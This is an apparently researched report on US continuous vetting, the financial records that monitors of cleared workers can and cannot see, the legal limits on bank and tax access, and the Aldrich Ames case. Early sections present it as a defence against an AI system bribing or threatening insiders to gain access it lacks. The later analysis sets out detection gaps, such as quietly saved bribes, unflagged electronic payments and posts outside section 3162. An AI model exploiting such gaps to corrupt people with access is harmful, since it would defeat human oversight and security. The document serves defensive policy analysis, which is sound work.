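# Continuous vetting and financial monitoring as a defence against bribed or coerced cleared workers

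## What is continuous vetting, and what did it replace?

Continuous vetting is how the US government checks whether people it has trusted with secrets or sensitive posts still merit that trust. Automated systems search criminal, financial, travel and other records throughout a person's time in post and alert a reviewer to worrying results. It replaced periodic reinvestigation, in which investigators re-examined each person after a fixed number of years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, runs most of the programme and conducts about 95% of the government's background investigations.

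### Clearances and the people who hold them

A security clearance is a finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. It comes in three levels. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit arm of Congress, defines them by the harm a leak could cause to national security: "damage" for confidential information, "serious damage" for secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret. Before seeing classified information, a clearance holder must also meet the conditions in President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which requires them to need the particular information for their job, sign a nondisclosure agreement and consent in writing to checks of their financial, credit and travel records. The order's definition of employees includes soldiers, consultants and contractors' staff.

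GAO reported an official estimate that about 4.2 million people were eligible for a clearance in October 2015. More recent figures count people enrolled in continuous vetting, some of whom do not have clearances. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, gave DCSA's figure of about 948,000 enrolled contractor staff, roughly a quarter of total enrolment, which implies that about 3.8 million people are enrolled.

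*Executive Order 13764* (Obama, 2017) defined a sensitive position as one whose occupant could have "a material adverse effect on the national security", with or without access to classified information. For example, a technician who maintains a critical system may be able to disable it without ever reading a secret document.

A bribed or coerced worker is dangerous because they can get past guards, passwords and locked doors with their own authorised access. The risk is greater when only a few people have that access. If three or four people hold the keys to a cipher system or can send a software update to a whole network, a recruiter may need to win over only one of them. One corrupt member of a group of hundreds who share a task can usually do only limited harm, and colleagues may notice. The 1995 order already sets an extra requirement for some of the people in sensitive positions. Those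 with regular access to cryptographic systems, the identities of covert agents or especially sensitive nuclear weapons designs must file financial disclosure reports that also cover their spouses and dependent children.

Vetting is relevant to AI because a capable system with a harmful aim, whether its own or its operator's, might lack the access to carry it out, such as entry to a building or credentials for an isolated network. It could try to bribe or threaten a person who has that access, since software can send both messages and electronic payments. Vetting rules written with foreign intelligence services in mind could also apply to these cases. Obama required investigating agencies to refer signs of "coercion, influence, or pressure" against national security interests to the FBI, regardless of who applied the pressure.

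The programme covers only people who work for the executive branch or on its behalf, and some others whose dealings with that branch require vetting. It normally doesn't cover an engineer at a private utility or an AI company who does no government work, no matter how critical the system they are responsible for.

### The old schedule and its gaps

Section 3.4 of *Executive Order 12968, Access to Classified Information* required periodic reinvestigation because "circumstances and characteristics may change dramatically over time", and called for the same care as in the first investigation. This reasoning was sensible, since a person who was solvent and content at 25 may be insolvent and unhappy at 40.

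The Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*, a 2021 news release, put the interval at ten years for secret clearances and five for top secret. The schedule was looser in practice. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a trade blog post by Jones from July 2026, cites a 2017 job aid that gave intervals of ten and six years and described both as extensions forced by the backlog of cases.

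Periodic reinvestigation can miss a new problem for years. If trouble starts at a random point in a ten-year cycle, the average wait for the next review is five years, and the investigation then takes months. The government aimed to finish the fastest 90% of reinvestigations within 195 days. GAO found that 84% of the agencies it reviewed met that goal in at least three of the four quarters of fiscal 2012, but only 22% did so in fiscal 2016. Agencies could reinvestigate sooner if they had reason to doubt someone, but they relied on a colleague, a police force or the worker to report the problem.

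A 2021 case shows how much faster continuous vetting can be. On July 31, DCSA received an alert about an arrest warrant for a cleared person. The charges, which included attempted murder, arose from an incident the day before. Police made the arrest, and the person lost access. Heather Green, who then ran the agency's vetting risk operations, told the Department of Defense that the next reinvestigation would have come five and a half years later. Automated checks work well in a case like this because a warrant enters a government database almost at once, but a secret payment may never appear in one.

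### How the government ended reinvestigation

Defense Department researchers had been studying how to monitor records between investigations since 2001, before the present programme existed. *Executive Order 13467* (Bush, 2008) made this a presidential requirement by adding "continuous evaluation" to the 1995 order. (Jones and some others date the requirement to 2017, when President Obama restated it.) Agencies missed the first target date, in 2010. After a cleared contractor carried out the Washington Navy Yard shooting in September 2013, a White House review urged faster action, but the new target of September 2014 slipped to December 2016.

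President Obama's January 2017 order described continuous evaluation as a set of automated record checks and business rules. It also introduced the broader term "continuous vetting", which was to apply to everyone the executive branch vets, including people without a clearance.

A 2008 plan had proposed replacing reinvestigations with an automated method, but GAO found in November 2017 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets clearance policy, no longer intended to do so. Defense officials objected that they could not afford both. They expected more frequent reinvestigations of certain clearance holders to cost $1.8 billion over five years. The department moved towards the automated method because of cost and backlog as well as security.

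In 2018, the Director of National Intelligence set out the requirements for continuous evaluation in a directive known as SEAD 6, and in March issued guidelines for carrying them out, according to GAO's web page *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*. That same month, the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, which aimed to speed up hiring, align the government's vetting processes and replace reinvestigation with continuous vetting. The backlog was about 725,000 cases that April, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025).

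No president has repealed the duty to reinvestigate. Instead, joint guidance issued in February 2020 said that enrolment in an adequate continuous vetting programme satisfied that duty, according to Jones, who relies on a fact sheet about the guidance. This made it possible to drop the reinvestigation schedule without a new order.

By late 2021 DCSA had enrolled every service member, civilian and contractor with a Defense Department clearance, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. August 2022 guidance to contractors, reproduced by the news site HSToday, stated that periodic reinvestigations "will not be conducted" for their cleared staff. DCSA (2026) announced the same policy again on May 19, 2026, as if it were new. The guidance behind that announcement, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), changed only the date from which contractors count the five years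 to a worker's next questionnaire.

The formal end came a few weeks later. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) states that DCSA retired its reinvestigation products at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions, though it will finish cases that agencies had already ordered. Few were still ordering them. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 and 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. (The US fiscal year begins in October, so the latter quarter ran from April to June.)

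### What remains of the periodic look

Cleared workers still fill in a long form. Contractor staff at every clearance level must submit a new personnel vetting questionnaire every five years. For people with a secret clearance, that is twice as often as under the old ten-year cycle. DCSA says current details make the automated checks more effective and save investigators time in locating people. The form is limited as evidence of bribery because it depends on the worker's own answers. Workers also still have a separate duty to report certain events as they happen.

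Full investigations now usually follow an alert. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, staff first decide whether an alert is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators and adjudicators then gather facts, and the agency may help the worker resolve the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) notes that the few remaining national security reinvestigations mainly serve to resolve significant issues until new products are ready.

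Periodic reinvestigation examined every cleared worker, but rarely. Under continuous vetting, records are checked all the time and an investigator is sent mainly when a record looks wrong, although agencies also contribute their own information and some checks still run on a timetable. Debts or arrests that appear in a database will come to notice years sooner than before, but a worker whose corruption leaves no trace in the records may now go without the full reinvestigation that would eventually have taken place. The histories of convicted spies provide some evidence of how often such a reinvestigation would have uncovered a bribe.

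### Stages, enrolment and delays

The government is introducing continuous vetting in three stages, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. In 2021 the Defense Department's cleared staff were at stage 1.25, which concentrated on a few high-value sources, mainly criminal and terrorism records. Stage 1.5 was to add suspicious financial activity and foreign travel, and the department said that periodic reinvestigation would become unnecessary once that stage began. The monitoring most relevant to bribery therefore began only at stage 1.5. The national security workforce is now at that stage, and the Performance Accountability Council expects to move it to 2.0 in fiscal 2028 if the necessary software is ready. It is less clear what 2.0 will add; in 2021 officials were still discussing whether to include social media.

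By the third quarter of fiscal 2026 the government had enrolled 78% of its vetted workforce in continuous vetting. Most of those not yet enrolled were outside the cleared population, which the council had already reported as fully enrolled. Among staff in "non-sensitive public trust" posts, who could damage confidence in government but not national security, the share was 54%, up from 35% a quarter earlier. Agencies were supposed to enrol all of these staff by September 30, 2025. OPM, the government's personnel office, acknowledged in its memo *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* that agencies had missed the deadline, and told them to finish enrolling these staff. The council now aims to cover the entire workforce, including low-risk posts, by September 2028.

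Enrolment figures can also overstate coverage. In a May 2025 note on government-wide enrolment, GAO reported that DCSA's director had confirmed that some enrolled personnel were not under continuous vetting. GAO did not say how many, or whether any of them held clearances.

The Performance Accountability Council rates its own progress on four goals. In that quarter it gave a "Poor", the second-lowest of five grades, to risk management, the goal that includes continuous vetting. It gave the other three goals a "Fair". The council blamed delays in improving continuous vetting, which it said "limit effectiveness". The grade reflects missed targets and milestones, so it does not measure how many corrupt workers the checks find or miss.

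Much of the delay comes from one IT project. In 2015 intruders reached government systems that held vetting files on more than 22 million people, which would help a recruiter choose whom to approach. The Defense Department began building a replacement, the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019. Czyz (2026) told Congress on GAO's behalf, in *Personnel Vetting*, that the target was now the end of fiscal 2027 and that the schedule was still unreliable, partly because managers had not analysed which risks could delay it. The department had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems by 2024 and expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031. The end date for Trusted Workforce 2.0 as a whole has moved from fiscal 2026 to fiscal 2028.

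Continuous vetting still runs on the older systems, with more people enrolled and more alerts to handle than when the reform began. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the NBIS delays had disrupted their continuous vetting. About half (51%) said the wider reform had improved their ability to manage risk, but the question was about bringing in new staff, so the answers are weak evidence of how well the checks catch someone who turns corrupt after years in the job.

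## Which financial records can the monitors see, and what does the law keep from them?

The routine checks cover a cleared worker's debts, some public records and any transactions that a bank or other business has reported to the Treasury. They do not cover the worker's bank balance, card purchases or tax returns. Investigators can obtain bank records, but usually only once they have a reason to look at that person. A bribe can therefore go unseen unless it leads to a report or the worker attracts suspicion in some other way.

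### Seven categories of data

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) lists seven categories of data in its *Continuous Evaluation Frequently Asked Questions* (2020): clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit reports and commercial public records. Agencies must confirm that the record behind an alert belongs to the right person, and they cannot act on an alert alone.

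Of the records checked in continuous vetting, only suspicious financial activity, credit reports and commercial public records bear directly on money. A trip abroad or an arrest may add to a suspicion of bribery, but neither shows that the worker was paid. ODNI removes people from the system when they leave government work, so the checks would not catch money they receive later.

Credit bureaus are private companies that compile credit reports from data that lenders, card issuers and debt collectors send them, usually once a month. A new loan, a missed payment or a debt in collection changes the report. Lenders generally don't report a missed payment until it is 30 days late, so money trouble can take a month or two to appear.

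A credit report shows what a person owes and whether they pay on time, but not their salary, their savings or where they got the money for a repayment. This makes it more useful for spotting a motive for taking a bribe than for spotting the bribe itself. A worker who uses a bribe to clear overdue debts may therefore look like a lower risk afterwards.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, keeps a database of reports that the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 requires. Filers submit about 88,000 a day, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026). Most filers are businesses, and two types of report they file matter most for monitoring cleared workers.

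A suspicious activity report depends on someone's judgement. Banks must file one when they know of or suspect a violation of law, or see suspicious activity, in transactions above $5,000. For money services businesses, such as money transmitters, the threshold is $2,000. Firms normally have 30 days to file after they detect the suspicious facts, so a report is delayed if the firm takes a long time to notice a pattern.

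A bank must file a currency transaction report when it handles more than $10,000 in cash for one person in a day, whether or not it suspects wrongdoing. Several smaller transactions can add up to that total, and splitting up a deposit to stay below the threshold is a crime (CoinDesk, 2020). The database also holds customs reports of cash carried across the border and reports that individuals must file about their foreign bank accounts.

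These records do not let monitors see the account itself. If a bank finds an electronic payment unremarkable, it files nothing, whatever the payment was for. A later section covers how often banks recognise illicit money. Sean Bigley, a former background investigator who later defended clearance holders, confirmed in an article for ClearanceJobs that investigators do not normally look at bank accounts or card transactions. They would see transactions that financial firms had flagged, large cash transactions, and cash purchases of instruments such as money orders, but not, for instance, regular Venmo payments to a domestic worker.

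**Commercial public records.** Companies gather records from courts and government offices and sell access to them. ODNI's *Continuous Evaluation Records* (2024), the official notice describing the evaluation system, gives civil, criminal and tax information as examples. Those records can reveal a lawsuit over a debt, a bankruptcy or a tax lien (the government's claim on property for unpaid tax). An entry appears only after someone files the matter with a court or public office, often long after the trouble began. The notice does not mention property deeds or vehicle registrations, the public records most likely to show sudden wealth, but its list is not exhaustive, so the checks may include them.

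### What workers consent to

Applicants for a clearance fill in a questionnaire called the SF-86. OPM's 2016 revision ends with several releases for them to sign. One lets investigators collect financial, credit, employment and other information from almost any source, and another lets them obtain credit reports. Both remain valid as long as the person needs a clearance or holds a sensitive post, and both expressly cover continuous evaluation.

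The general release in the SF-86 states that banks and lenders may require "separate specific releases", so signing the form does not open a person's accounts to the government.

The consent is voluntary only in a formal sense. OPM warns applicants that it cannot complete an investigation if they leave out information, and that a credit freeze may also prevent it from doing so. Cleared workers may opt out of continuous evaluation, but ODNI says the agency then cannot renew their eligibility. DCSA has contractor staff renew their releases when they fill out the questionnaire every five years. It began replacing the SF-86 with a simpler form in April 2026 and had collected just over 300 of the new forms by the end of June, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

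Congress authorized the checks by statute in December 2015. Section 11001 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Enhanced personnel security programs*, directs agencies to combine information from government databases, commercial and public sources, credit bureaus and social media, though ODNI's 2020 guidance excluded social media from the automated checks. The information may include a worker's finances or signs that the worker is vulnerable to blackmail. The section does not require banks to hand anything over.

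The law also requires less than the word "continuous" suggests. An agency must check each person at least twice every five years, at random or irregular times. DCSA's near-constant monitoring is executive policy, so a future administration could cut it back sharply without breaking this law. The 2015 version also required each agency's inspector general to review its programme, but Congress repealed that requirement in December 2023.

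The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets an employer obtain a person's credit report if the employer tells the person and gets their written permission. The SF-86 includes a credit release for this purpose. The checks count as "soft" inquiries and do not lower the person's credit score, though a credit bureau may tell the person that the government has looked.

The Act gives cleared workers less protection than other employees when a bureau reports damaging public records to an employer. The bureau must normally either notify the person or follow strict procedures to keep the records complete and current, but the U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* lifts that duty for certain national security investigations.

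### Why bank accounts stay closed at first

The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 is the main reason monitors cannot freely watch a worker's bank account. Under the Act, a federal agency may obtain a customer's records from a bank only by certain means, including the customer's consent, a subpoena or a search warrant.

According to the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of financial records* and the sections that follow it, a customer's consent under this Act must identify the records and the purpose, can last no more than three months, and can be withdrawn before the bank discloses anything. To monitor accounts by consent, the government would need each worker to sign four forms a year. With about 3.8 million people enrolled, that would be some 15 million forms a year, before counting a separate form for each bank.

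The usual legal ways to compel disclosure risk warning the suspect. An agency that uses an administrative subpoena must send the customer a copy and then wait 10 days, or 14 if it mailed the copy, to give them time to object. A search warrant allows more secrecy because the agency has 90 days to notify the customer, and a court can extend this to 180. But a warrant requires evidence of a crime, which vetting officials may not have.

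The Act lets banks tell the government, without being asked, that they hold information relevant to a possible offence, but the tip may contain only identifying details and the nature of the suspected activity.

### What suspicion unlocks

Two powers let investigators see a cleared worker's bank records in secret. Under the first, a counterintelligence power, the FBI can require a bank to produce records if a senior official certifies in writing that the bureau wants them for an investigation into international terrorism or "clandestine intelligence activities". The FBI does not need a judge's approval beforehand, and it can forbid the bank to tell the customer.

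The 1978 Act originally allowed banks to answer such requests but did not require them to. Some refused, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations*, and in 1986 Congress required banks to comply with the FBI's requests. A 2015 amendment to the U.S. Code requires each request to name a specific customer, entity or account, so the FBI cannot use this power to collect the records of the whole cleared workforce.

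A parallel provision in the U.S. Code, *Disclosures to FBI for counterintelligence purposes*, requires credit bureaus to tell the FBI which financial institutions a person has used, if their files show it. The FBI must again provide a written certification.

The second power applies only to people with access to classified information. Congress created it in 1994, and it appears in section 3162 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Requests by authorized investigative agencies*. It relies on the written consent that President Clinton's 1995 order made a condition of access. That consent lasts as long as the access does and can continue for up to three years afterwards, so this power outlasts the automated checks. An agency may request a person's financial records if it also has one of these grounds:

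- It has reasonable grounds, based on credible information, to believe that the person is or may be passing secrets to a foreign power.
- It has credible information that the person has run up excessive debts, or has become wealthier than anything it knows about them can explain.
- The person had the ability and opportunity to disclose particular secrets that a foreign power is known to have obtained.

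An official at or above the level of assistant secretary or assistant director must sign the request. The bank has 30 days to comply, and the agency can order it to keep the request secret if disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation or someone's safety. The bank can challenge the request in court.

These grounds suit a classic spy case better than some other kinds of corruption. Suppose a criminal group, or an AI system acting on its own behalf, paid a technician to sabotage a network. No secrets would have gone to a foreign power, so the agency would have to rely on debt or unexplained wealth. If the technician held a sensitive post but had no access to classified information, section 3162 might not apply, because it depends on consent that goes with that access.

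Unexplained wealth is also a somewhat circular ground for seeing bank records. Those records are among the best evidence that someone has more money than they should, but an agency cannot use this power to see them until it has found signs of the wealth elsewhere, perhaps from a bank's report to the Treasury, a colleague or an expensive house. A worker who quietly saves a bribe may produce none of these signs.

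### Tax records

Section 6103 of the tax code generally prohibits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing a person's tax information with other agencies, with exceptions such as when the taxpayer consents. The prohibition still applies when an agency uses section 3162, which expressly preserves it. Criminal investigators can ask a court for access to returns, but vetting officials have no comparable routine power.

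This keeps the monitors from seeing declared income and unpaid tax. An agency knows what it pays a worker, but it may not know what a spouse earns or what the family receives from investments, so it has trouble judging whether the household can afford a new house. Unpaid tax may put a worker under pressure for years before it appears in a public record.

GAO's *Security Clearances* covers civilian employees and contractors whom agencies found eligible for clearances between April 2006 and December 2011. About 8,400 of them, or 3.4%, owed a total of about $85 million in unpaid tax in June 2012. Half of those who owed tax had agreed repayment plans with the IRS.

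Government Executive's *Employees Who Qualify for Security Clearances Owe $85M in Back Taxes* (2013) reported that about three-quarters of the cleared workers with tax debts had fallen into debt after they were cleared. At that time the government had no process for finding new tax debts during a clearance. It learned of them if the worker reported the debt, if a security manager heard that the worker's wages were being docked, or when the clearance was up for renewal. Discovery at renewal is less likely now that periodic reinvestigation has ended, although workers still update their questionnaires.

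To close the gap, an interagency group studied regular access to tax-debt information, but the IRS objected that this would violate section 6103, according to Government Executive's *Millions in Tax Debt Won’t Stop You from Qualifying for a Pentagon Security Clearance* (2014). GAO reported in 2014 that the group had considered asking for an exception to the law and hoped to have an automated check by 2017. A year later, GAO found that the work was still in early planning. ODNI's 2024 notice mentions tax information only as an example of commercial public records, which suggests that the system still has no direct feed from the IRS. The system can find a tax lien, but many people who owe tax don't have one.

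### What the government keeps about the people it monitors

The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to tell the public what records they keep on individuals and how they share them. ODNI's notice says the evaluation system stores each person's name, Social Security number, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and passport details, and the results of the checks. These identifiers do not include bank account numbers or cryptocurrency addresses. The system searches by the worker's own details, so it is less likely to find money held by a relative or a company.

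In 2024, ODNI widened the system to cover people in non-sensitive posts and include periodic surveys of workers and their supervisors, according to the preamble to *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024). The surveys are meant to detect worrying behaviour early. They might pick up a change in a worker's spending that no database records, if the supervisor notices and reports it.

ODNI may pass records to law enforcement, to intelligence agencies and, in some circumstances, to foreign governments. It has exempted many of the records from the parts of the Privacy Act that let people see and correct what an agency holds about them. A worker can still answer an allegation before losing a clearance, but may never learn of an error that prompted an inquiry if the inquiry went no further.

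### The 2026 audit of bank reports

In February 2026, the Treasury's inspector general published an audit of how FinCEN gives other agencies access to its database. According to the audit, about 14,000 people at some 450 outside agencies could search the database directly in 2019. Another 11 agencies held complete copies of the data and had given about 35,000 people access to them.

The auditors found that FinCEN had poor records of who had access and why. It had never documented its decision to give agencies complete copies. Its own rules required it to reassess at least every five years whether agencies still needed them, but it had no evidence of doing so. One banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had a complete copy for more than ten years without a written agreement. FinCEN cut off that access in 2022.

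FinCEN's lists also disagreed on how many agencies had complete copies of the data. One showed 13 and another 14, but the true number was 11. The auditors also tested 53 agreements for direct searches and found that FinCEN could not produce the form assessing the agency's need for 45 of them. FinCEN had not updated its main public notice about the data since April 2014, and the auditors concluded that the notice did not clearly disclose the copies to the public.

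FinCEN accepted all 14 recommendations. It told the auditors that it had renewed more than 70% of its agreements and would reassess access to complete copies every five years, but the auditors had not verified these changes when they published. The audit covers permissions and paperwork and does not show that anyone misused the data. It could not have determined whether any of the 35,000 users of the copies did so, because FinCEN kept no list of those users and the auditors did not test how the agencies had chosen them.

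The weak controls matter for security as well as privacy. An insider with access to the reports might check whether a bank had filed one on them, or help a recruiter find cleared workers with money problems.

### The case for limits and the case for wider access

One civil liberties objection concerns errors in credit reports. In the law journal article *Continuous Evaluation and Credit Reports*, Andrew Woodbury argues that credit bureaus tolerate errors in the reports of millions of people because they have little financial incentive to investigate disputes properly. Automated checks could flag the same false debt repeatedly, whereas periodic reinvestigation might raise it only once in several years, so Woodbury wants a central record of issues that officials have already resolved. He also calls for tests of whether the checks flag some groups unfairly.

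Innocent people also appear in Treasury reports. Bigley gives the examples of recreational gamblers, small business owners and people who send money overseas, and says that a truthful, lawful explanation usually settles the matter. But the worker must still explain a transaction that may be years old, on the basis of a confidential report. Wider access would lead to more of these inquiries and expose the finances of spouses and others who share an account but never agreed to be monitored. A central store of cleared workers' bank records would also be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, a serious concern after the 2015 theft of vetting files.

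The argument for wider access is that the checks are good at finding people who owe money, but a successful bribe leaves a person with more of it. On this view, it makes little sense for the government to examine a worker's credit card debts every month while having no routine way to learn about a large unexplained deposit. Cleared workers have also already accepted intrusive questions about their health, relationships and finances, and a single corrupt worker in the right post can do enormous damage.

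These arguments support some kinds of access more strongly than others. A check that showed vetting officials only whether a worker had unpaid federal tax would intrude little and would close a gap that GAO has measured. Standing access to bank accounts would be far more intrusive, and its value would depend on whether software could pick out a bribe among millions of households' ordinary payments. It would also miss any money that never entered an account the government knew about.

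The table below sets out what each record can reveal under the present rules.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it leaves out | When vetting officials or investigators can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit report | Debts, new loans, late payments | Income, savings, the source of repayments | Routinely |
| Suspicious activity report | Transactions that a bank or other firm found suspicious | Anything the firm missed or thought normal | Routinely |
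| Currency transaction report | Cash transactions above $10,000 in a day | Electronic payments, smaller cash sums | Routinely |
| Commercial public records | Debt lawsuits, bankruptcies, tax liens | Money matters that no one has filed publicly | Routinely |
| Bank and card records | Balances, deposits, transfers, purchases | Cash kept at home, accounts not yet identified | With short-term consent, legal process or a counterintelligence or section 3162 request |
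| Tax records | Declared income, unpaid tax | Undeclared income | With the taxpayer's consent or under another exception, such as a court order |

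## Have debt and unexplained wealth exposed spies?

Sudden wealth helped investigators catch Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow for almost nine years. But a colleague had to report it first, and the arrest came more than four years later. Among Americans who began spying after 1990 and for whom payment data exist, most received no money, so they had no new wealth to notice. Debt is an even weaker sign, because many honest people owe money. The government's rules treat both debt and unexplained wealth as grounds for concern.

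### Guideline F

Adjudicators, the officials who decide whether a person may hold or keep a clearance, follow the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also called SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued the directive as Security Executive Agent, the head of clearance policy. Its 13 guidelines, lettered A to M, cover subjects such as foreign influence, drug use and, in Guideline F, money.

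The guideline lists nine conditions that could disqualify someone. Most concern debt or conduct that tends to go with it: being unable or unwilling to pay debts, a history of not meeting obligations, consistent overspending, borrowing to gamble and hiding gambling losses. Fraud and failure to file or pay income tax also count. Only one condition concerns unexplained wealth, and it applies when a person's lifestyle, rise in net worth or money transfers do not fit their known legal income. The guideline sets no dollar thresholds, so adjudicators must judge how much debt or wealth is too much.

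Seven conditions can count in the person's favour. An adjudicator may excuse a debt problem that is old and unlikely to recur, or one caused by events largely outside the person's control, such as illness, job loss or divorce, if the person then acted responsibly. It also helps if the person gets financial counselling, keeps to a repayment plan, settles with the tax authority or documents a reasonable dispute over the debt. For unexplained affluence, the main defence is that the money came from a legal source. Adjudicators weigh all this against the rest of the person's life, including whether they reported the problem themselves, and must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

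These conditions rest on two theories. One is that debt helps predict who can be bought, because a person who owes more than they can pay has a reason to raise money illegally. (Guideline F also treats debt as a possible sign of poor self-control, or of a hidden problem such as gambling or alcohol abuse.) The other is that unexplained wealth may reveal who has already been bought. SEAD 4 names espionage as a possible source of it, whereas the earlier wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) referred only to profitable crime in general.

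A worker in debt may have done nothing wrong, and help with a repayment plan could remove the danger. But a worker with unexplained wealth may already be passing secrets, so finding out where the money came from is urgent. Guideline F gives credit for repaying debts, so an adjudicator needs to ask where the repayment money came from, in case it was a bribe.

### Ames's debts and his spending

In September 1983 Ames became a counterintelligence branch chief at CIA headquarters, with access to the agency's operations involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide. His marriage was ending, and according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he agreed to pay his first wife $12,600 in instalments and take on $33,350 of credit card and other debts. He also had a new car loan, and his expenses rose when his future second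 wife, Rosario Casas, moved in with him.

Ames said he first thought of espionage between December 1984 and February 1985. In April he offered information to the Soviet embassy in Washington for $50,000, slightly more than the two sums in the separation agreement combined. He collected the money in cash on May 17.

Ames later told the committee's chairman that his was "not a truly desperate situation" and that he had overreacted, although this sequence seems a good fit for the theory that debt predicts corruption. The CIA Inspector General also emphasized Ames's perception that he faced severe financial problems. A credit check in early 1985 might have found nothing worse than the loans and card balances of a man going through a divorce, and Guideline F now lists divorce among the circumstances that can excuse debt.

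Aldrich Ames kept spying after he had cleared his debts. In June 1985, with no promise of further payment, he gave the Soviets documents that identified more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. Later that year they told him they had set aside another $2 million for him. By his arrest he had received about $2.5 million.

He spent much of it openly. From April 1985 to November 1993 he took home $336,164 in pay from the CIA and spent at least $1,397,300, more than four times as much. In August 1989, on a salary of less than $70,000 a year, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia. He bought a Jaguar and later traded it for a new one. During his posting in Rome from 1986 to 1989, colleagues talked about how much he spent, and one knew of telephone bills of $5,000 a month.

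Ames explained his wealth by letting colleagues believe that Rosario came from a rich Colombian family and drew income from its business. Some of her friends had told CIA investigators much the same in 1984, before the first Soviet payment, and the agency had not checked. When the security officer in Rome raised the couple's spending with the senior CIA officer there, the story of family money seems to have settled the matter. Ames also had a notarised letter drawn up to make the house look like a gift from his mother-in-law. He expected someone to ask about it, but nobody did.

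There was some reason to believe such a story. In 1988 a CIA employee had reported that another officer in the same division was spending far more than his or her salary. The agency's investigator confirmed the spending but found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. For a year, that inquiry occupied the only investigator assigned to the betrayed operations. Both officers had shown the same warning sign and could offer the same sort of explanation, so only a check on the source of the money could distinguish them.

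### How the inquiry stalled

In November 1989 a colleague who knew the couple well told the CIA's Counterintelligence Center that Ames had had little money before Rome and now seemed rich. The colleague also knew that Rosario's family was not wealthy. The investigator who took up the tip searched several of the kinds of record that continuous vetting now covers, which makes the case a rough test of their value:

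- Property records gave the price of the house and showed no mortgage.
- The Treasury had reports of three large transactions: cash deposits of $13,000 in 1985 and $15,000 in 1986, and the exchange of Italian lira for about $22,000 after Rome.
- A credit check showed nothing unusual, though it did reveal which local banks Ames used.
- A credit union account showed a $25,000 loan towards the Jaguar, which made the car look less suspicious.

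These results suggest that cash and property records are more useful than the credit report. An automated system might have flagged the first deposit in 1985, four years before the colleague spoke up, but a reviewer would have had to decide whether a single $13,000 deposit mattered. According to the Inspector General, CIA officers did not consider the transactions particularly significant even in 1990, when they also had the tip and knew about the house.

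The investigator then left the inquiry in January 1990 for a two-month training course and afterwards had to pursue other leads, some of them overseas. Managers assigned no one else to the work. In December the investigator asked for a full reinvestigation of Ames, which the Office of Security completed in April 1991.

That reinvestigation gathered testimony that no database holds. Colleagues described a standard of living that a government salary could not explain, a house bought with cash, and frequent contacts with Soviet and East European officials. One said it would be no surprise if Ames were a spy, then withdrew the remark. The security officer who assessed the file nevertheless concluded that it had no counterintelligence implications. The Ames case therefore supports periodic reinvestigation, because the interviews produced good evidence, but it also counts against it, because the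 reviewer dismissed that evidence.

Ames also passed a polygraph that month. The examiners knew in general terms that there were questions about his money, but no one had given them the details. They asked whether he was concealing financial difficulties, a question suited to a man in debt. In July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on little evidence, that Rosario's family was prominent and financially stable. By the autumn the investigators had put the inquiry into Ames on hold.

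### What the bank records added

The loss of agents, not Ames's unexplained wealth, revived the search for a spy. The Soviet Union had arrested one CIA source after another in 1985 and 1986, and ten of the people Ames betrayed were executed. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 employees who had known about the betrayed operations and chose 29 for closer attention. Ames was the only one of the 29 whose finances the team decided to examine, apparently because he was the only one already linked to unexplained wealth.

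Investigators first requested Ames's financial records in June 1992. Card companies reported that he and his wife charged as much as $30,000 a month, and the bills revealed foreign trips he had not declared. In bank records, investigators found about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits, none of it from his salary. In August they found that deposits in 1985 and 1986 had followed his meetings with a Soviet embassy official, Sergey Chuvakhin. Family wealth or even smuggling could have explained a large balance, but not why the deposits followed those meetings.

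Aldrich Ames's bank records did not prove espionage. The FBI opened an intensive investigation of him in 1993, using wiretaps, searches and physical surveillance. That September, agents searching his household rubbish found a torn note about a secret meeting. They arrested him in February 1994.

Much of the delay was avoidable. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the legal power the CIA used in 1992 to obtain the bank records had been available in 1989, and that the deposit data had been available on request since 1986. Security officials later said they had not known they could seek records from other banks. Two years and seven months passed between the colleague's tip and the first request for bank records. The committee held the agency's leaders responsible for giving such an important case to a single junior investigator.

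The committee recommended that, after any known betrayal, the CIA should systematically analyse everyone who had access to the lost information and check the suspects for unexplained wealth and unreported travel or contacts. Congress created the section 3162 power to request bank records in the year of the arrest.

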